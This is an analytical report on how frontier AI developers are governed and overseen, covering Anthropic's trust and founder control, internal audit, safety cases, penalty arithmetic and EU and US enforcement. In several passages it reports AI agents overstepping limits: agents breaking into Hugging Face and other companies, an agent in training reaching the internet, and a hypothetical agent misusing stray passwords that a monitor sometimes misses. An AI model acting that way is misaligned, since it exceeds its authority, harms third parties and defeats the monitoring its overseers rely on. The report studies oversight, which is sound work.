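That majority depends on a seat the trust can't fill alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates a seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a release and the other three didn't, the seventh would decide, and the founders could have blocked any candidate they expected to side with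 the trust. If the seat were empty, the tied vote would normally leave management's plan in place.

The seven co-founders also control 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote through a company called Founder LLC. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven directs this vote, so four people can decide most matters that go to shareholders.

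Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers over the trustees' objections. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

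| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | About 26% at the restructuring | None |
| Directors it chooses | All the company's directors | Three of seven; it nominates a fourth |
| What directors must weigh on safety | Only the mission | Shareholders, people the company affects, and the public purpose |
| Direct power over a release | Yes, through its safety committee | No |
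| Who can weaken its powers | Its own board, after notice to California | Founders and employees together |

The Foundation has far more formal power over a release than the trustees do. But the trustees are more clearly separate from the company they oversee, since nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it controls. Neither design guarantees the overseers a source of information that management doesn't control.

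### A board's own investigators

The board of a large company usually relies on internal audit for information that is independent of senior management. Schuett uses the term for a specific team that checks how well a company manages its risks, works separately from senior management and reports directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. The people who build and sell a product manage its risks day to day, and risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups but do not take part in it.

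When the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit both report to the board, it gets two accounts of the same risk. The chief risk officer might report that an agent oversteps its authority once in 1,000 tasks. The head of internal audit would then tell the board how far to trust that figure, and might warn that it is less reliable because the testers used only easy cases.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that an internal audit team could check whether tests of a model reflect its real behaviour, whether monitoring and access controls would contain a dangerous model, or whether the right people approve releases and hear about problems. Checking models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the findings go out of date fastest. Checking how a company makes decisions is cheaper and the findings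 last longer, but it can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures but left known software weaknesses unpatched.

In principle, internal auditors can see everything they need. Without interviews and incident records, they can confirm that a company has a sensible procedure but not that anybody follows it. Model weights and security details are more dangerous to share, so Gomez and colleagues suggest closely monitored sessions and secure rooms. If a company still withholds technical evidence, the auditors should tell the board that their assurance is limited.

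In the release example, an internal auditor could question both the engineer and her colleague in sales, without needing an approved list of names or asking them to break a promise of confidentiality. Schuett also proposes that whistleblowers could contact internal audit, since it is independent of management but can keep sensitive information inside the company.

Few people know both auditing and frontier AI. A company could staff internal audit with its own employees, an outside firm, or both. Employees can work with secret material more safely, but outsiders may doubt that they will judge their own company impartially. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in specialists when necessary. They also want a waiting period before employees audit controls they helped to design. Monzo, a British bank, started with an outside firm in 2018 and had moved most of the work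 in-house by 2024.

Companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of model testing would miss two or three releases. They recommend annual audits for slow-changing matters such as who can approve a release, more frequent audits after serious incidents, and automated checks of logs and access controls. A rapid review of a new problem takes six to eight weeks, which is too long for a developer that plans to release a model in three weeks, so the auditors would have to check the testing process before the company needed its results.

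Managers can also capture internal auditors informally, even when the auditors formally report directly to the board. Schuett therefore treats outside auditors as a necessary complement. He cites studies in other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but that link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

In the 2024 revision of his paper, Schuett wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function of this kind. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues also identified none, and they found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' company-wide governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. Anthropic has a team that tries to show how the company's alignment methods could fail, which is part of what an internal audit function would do.

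Stock-market listings may change this, because the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. But internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, and a team set up to satisfy investors might never look at how an AI agent behaves. The team's reporting line would matter too. OpenAI promised to create an audit and risk committee on the company's board, though Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that it exists. If internal auditors reported only to that committee, the Foundation would still depend on the company for its information, so the auditors would also need to report to the Foundation's safety committee.

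### Whether better-informed directors would choose caution

A fully informed board may still choose an early launch. Strine argues that large investment funds push companies for quick returns and threaten to replace managers who don't deliver them, while people outside the company bear much of the harm. In the invented release decision, a fully informed board that cared only about shareholders would choose the same early launch as management, because waiting costs the company more than it saves.

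Both developers have tried to weaken this pressure. OpenAI's directors may not weigh profit against safety, and Anthropic's public investors will hold only 49.9 per cent of the general vote. The trustees have no shares to protect. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but the rest is substantial. Amodei holds about 245 million shares, so each $1 rise in the share price adds about $245 million to his wealth, or $49 million after the pledge.

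The OpenAI Foundation has its own stake in the company, which Not For Private Gain values at about $190 billion. If a long delay cut the company's value by 5 per cent, the Foundation would lose $9.5 billion, more than nine times the minimum it planned to spend on grants in the year from March 2026. Its directors might sincerely believe that this money would do more good than the delay. The agreement with California requires them to disregard such a loss when they decide on safety, but nobody can observe what a director is thinking. A director who wants a fast launch can also argue that it serves the mission, because humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals.

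Strine also argues that employees whose pay depends on sales alone will treat their leaders' talk of ethics as branding. He wants boards to link pay to doing things the right way, make a specialised committee responsible for the main risks the company poses to others, and make it easier for staff to raise concerns. But a stronger voice for staff won't always strengthen the board. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their influence to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed.

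Directors who are protected from shareholders still face pressure from competitors, and a board that stops its own company's model can't make a rival stop too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Founders with a majority of the votes can believe this as firmly as any investor.

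## Proof of safety before proceeding, and the power to stop

If a regulator made every developer wait on the same terms, no board would have to worry that only its own company was waiting. The regulator would still have to decide when a developer may go ahead. Under a safety case requirement, a developer may not proceed until it has convinced someone else that its system is safe enough for a stated use.

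Buhl and colleagues trace safety cases to industries such as energy and transport, where companies once showed that a product was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules didn't encourage companies to look for every danger. A safety case instead requires a developer to explain why following its own safety framework keeps the risk acceptably low, not just report that it followed the framework.

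Requiring proof of safety before proceeding moves the work of gathering knowledge to the developer. Any gap in the safety case then counts against the developer, whereas under inspection the developer benefits if an inspector forgets to ask for a document.

### A safety case for the release decision

Suppose the board of the developer with three weeks to go will approve the release only if the chance of a serious incident in the first year is at most 1 per cent. With invented numbers, a very short safety case might look like this:

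| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | This version of the agent, for businesses that give it access only to the systems it needs, with the developer's monitoring running |
| Claim | The chance of a serious incident in the first year is at most 1 per cent |
| Argument | The agent seldom uses a password without permission, the monitor nearly always stops it, and few of the remaining cases would do serious harm |
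| Evidence | The agent used a stray password in 3 of 3,000 test tasks. The monitor missed 5 of 200 staged attempts. Engineers judge that 1 in 250 missed cases would become a serious incident |

The developer expects the agent to come across a stray password 100,000 times in the first year. At the rate in the tests, the agent would use the password 100 times, and the monitor would miss 2.5 of those. Multiplying 2.5 by 1 in 250 gives 1 per cent, so the case just meets the limit.

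A reviewer then challenges it. Three misuses in 3,000 tasks is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6 per 1,000, which would raise the chance of an incident to 2.6 per cent. The test of the monitor also used a small sample, which could roughly double the figure again. Staff staged the attempts that the monitor had to catch, and the agent's own attempts may look different, while the figure of 1 in 250 is not based on any test.

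The reviewer also asks which customers fall outside the scope. If the person who wrote the case has talked to the sales staff, she will know that a hospital plans to give the agent wide access to its records. The developer must then refuse the hospital for now or write a separate case for it.

The board can reject the release, narrow it or ask for better evidence. But more testing alone might not be enough. If the developer ran 30,000 tasks and found 30 misuses, the rate could still plausibly be 1.4 per 1,000, which is above the limit. The developer would then have to retrain the agent or improve the monitor to meet it.

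Statistics from use alone can't establish that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the limit is a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To show this from experience with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event. The example therefore relies on an "inability argument", that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried. The developer leaves a margin for some further training and a year of improvements in how people use the model, and must write a new safety case once these changes have used up the margin.

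The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm stops working when the model becomes capable enough. OpenAI has classified GPT-6 Astra as critical in cybersecurity, so it can hardly argue that the model is unable to help with a serious cyberattack. The company has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't use its abilities that way, and both are harder to prove.

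### The developer chooses the evidence

The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer seeking to proceed also writes the argument and selects the evidence. It can mislead without saying anything false. If a faulty model has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one test, a developer that runs five different tests has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one pass, and it can leave out the failures.

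Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. They cite surveys in which practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little other evidence for this. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate about using safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

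One remedy is to make the developer list its tests before it runs them, as medical researchers register their trials, so that a reviewer can ask about the four that the safety case doesn't mention. Another is to let the reviewer run her own tests and read the logs. The developer can also ask some of its staff to argue against the case. None of this helps if the reviewer wants to please the developer, so the choice of reviewer matters as much as her access.

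*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, to find out when governments do the auditing themselves. Public bodies were more involved where outsiders could suffer severe harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, officials help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

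Frontier AI resembles aviation on these measures, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They would leave most audits of company governance and security to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, though they call this estimate rough. The study describes how governments divide the work but does not assess whether the division succeeds.

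### Before training continues

A safety case written just before release comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

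The guidelines cover how a developer trains, contains and monitors a model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should store records of what agents do in a form nobody can alter, and track whether models recognise that they are in a test. The programs that grade a model shouldn't have access to its written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide what it is thinking. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

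Several senior managers would review each run's safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time.

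The automatic pause is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to lose time. The vetoes are not fully independent, because everyone who holds one works for the same chief executive. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would also give vetoes to the board and some of the technical staff. He would count an agent's attempt as an incident even if the company's defences stopped it. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

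By 18 November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, "may" review these decisions, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee may oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, the advisory group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leaders can reject. Neither document requires a reviewer from outside the company.

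### How large a penalty must be

A law could require safety cases, but a developer might still cut corners if it expected to gain by it. Let g be the gain from breaking the rule, a the chance that a regulator audits the developer, d the chance that an audit detects the breach, and F the penalty. A developer that breaks the rule gains g and expects to pay a × d × F. If it cares only about money, it will obey when

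a × d × F ≥ g, or F ≥ g / (a × d).

A developer might gain $500 million by launching early without the required tests. If the chance of an audit is 25 per cent and an audit detects half of all breaches, the developer has a 12.5 per cent chance of being fined. The fine must then be at least $500 million / 0.125, or $4 billion, to offset the gain. A fine of 3 per cent of a $40 billion turnover is $1.2 billion, so the developer would expect to pay $150 million and come out $350 million ahead.

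The $1.2 billion fine would be enough only if the chance of being caught reached about 42 per cent. Auditing every developer would achieve this if audits still detected half of all breaches. That is affordable because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and it would deter breaches more than a modest increase in the fine would.

Auditors can also wrongly find a breach. If they do this in 10 per cent of their audits of compliant developers, obeying the rule lowers the chance of a penalty after an audit from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, rather than to zero. The required penalty then rises to $5 billion. Compliant developers would sometimes have to pay it, and each would face an expected loss of $125 million from auditors' mistakes.

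### What a market restriction adds

A regulator that can block a model's release can take away the gain from dishonesty as well as fine the developer. Suppose it reviews every safety case before release, still detects only half of the breaches, and blocks the model whenever it finds one. A dishonest developer then gains $500 million half the time and pays the fine the other half, so any fine above $500 million makes dishonesty unprofitable. The $1.2 billion fine, which was far too small when the regulator audited a quarter of developers after release, is now more than enough.

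Having to withdraw a model after release adds to the penalty. If the developer earns a fifth of its $40 billion annual turnover in the EU and half of that is profit, each month without EU sales costs it about $333 million. An EU sales ban would have to last more than eight months for the lost profit and the $1.2 billion fine to total $4 billion.

Withdrawing a model from the market would also hurt its customers, so a regulator might hesitate if hospitals and banks depend on it. A developer that expects this hesitation will take the threat less seriously. Blocking a model before anyone relies on it is easier. But neither power stops a developer from benefiting from a model internally, for instance by using it to build the next one sooner, or from selling it elsewhere.

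### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, including before release, and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company that breaks the rules, for example by having inadequate safeguards, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

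The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, normally begins with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can demand documents and any further information needed to show compliance, and can fine a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the information isn't sufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

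The office sent its first requests within weeks of getting these powers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

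On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which took place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

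That admission suggests that d, the chance of detection, is low. Google's case also suggests this. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes the Commission's autumn requests as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. The Commission's questions may have made the companies more careful, but no public evidence connects the questions to a particular decision.

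It is also unclear whether the Commission could stop a model during testing. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the Commission could act after a break-in but couldn't order a developer to delay the test that leads to one. Companies may well contest even that power in court.

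Virkkunen has said a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, though she acknowledged that such warnings might be marketing. The same warning could also justify keeping the system inside the company, where the Commission's power is weakest.

### Promises without a penalty

In the United States, the federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but according to NDTV Profit no court can enforce it, so F in the deterrence condition is whatever embarrassment a company would suffer for breaking it.

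Anthropic had once gone further, committing in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under a new version, in force since 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

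The old promise applied directly to the decision an overseer would most like to influence, whereas the accord mainly concerns who checks the company. But Anthropic alone wrote the promise and could delete it. The accord has several signatories, who might notice if one of them ignored it, but neither the accord nor the promise gives an outsider the power to stop anything.

Competition explains the change. In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead that pauses for six weeks loses half that lead, and its customers may move to a rival with weaker safeguards. A binding rule for all developers would remove much of this disadvantage, except against rivals in other countries.

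### What stopped work in 2026

Developers nevertheless stopped or delayed important work several times in 2026.

| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | Who outside management could have ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by July: internal access to a long-running model | New kinds of failure during internal use | OpenAI | Perhaps the Foundation's safety committee |
| OpenAI, August: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra had critical cyber abilities | OpenAI | Perhaps the Foundation's safety committee |
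| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet on 20 September | OpenAI | Perhaps the Foundation's safety committee |
| OpenAI, September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI | The Foundation's safety committee; after a release, the Commission within the EU |
| Anthropic, November: the start of training for its next model | No incident, according to the company | Anthropic | Anthropic's board |

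The first pause followed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company stopped internal access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of each agent's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

The August pause was larger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Hugging Face, an outsider, contributed to this decision by noticing the break-in before OpenAI did, but it supplied only information, and OpenAI decided how to respond.

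In September, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged a problem. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, after barring its frontier models from the internet during training. The models now practise on stored copies of web pages. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that a company acting alone would think such a change worthwhile. But InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reports that Anthropic had begun to restrict access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy. The pause is more significant than its length suggests because it changed how OpenAI trains its models.

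The shelved release is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears, because OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its authority, and paying customers care about both. Mowshowitz reports that Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI also planned to train the same underlying model further. A developer would find it harder to hold back a model that customers would love and that endangered only people who don't use it.

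The Foundation's safety committee could have stopped that release itself, but its published powers don't clearly cover training. OpenAI presents the pauses as the company's own decisions.

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also won't use a new frontier model for research into more capable models for the first 14 days, and has moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work.

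Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's newsletter, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins. It adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, so the essay presented old news as a new sacrifice. The newsletter concedes that a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, which is a reason to believe Anthropic did move something. METR's researchers might also be able to check the dates, but they couldn't make Anthropic keep to them.

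Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution.

No regulator ordered any of these decisions, and probably none could have. California's law on frontier developers gives the state no power to stop training or a release. A court can order a company to stop, and at the end of September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. The judge would have to decide what counts as adequate, which is the question a safety case is supposed to answer. Mowshowitz notes that some commentators also doubt whether such an order would be consistent with the constitutional right to free speech.

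### Proposals for a legal power to stop

Both companies now say they want common rules. In June, Amodei proposed letting a government agency block or withdraw dangerous models, much as American regulators certify aircraft before they fly (described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* extended the idea to training. Regulators could stop a developer from training or using a model above a set level of ability unless its safeguards had improved to match. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a model build its own successor without human help.

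This would cover the internal work that a ban on sales misses. A regulator would need to know that the model exists and when its training ended, so the requirement depends on registration and inspectors inside the company. Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they did not specify who would enforce this or what role governments would play. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from being at a competitive disadvantage, and said OpenAI had paused its own training without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

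OpenAI would set the levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. A regulator that relied on such figures would have to trust the developer about when the developer's duty to prove safety begins.
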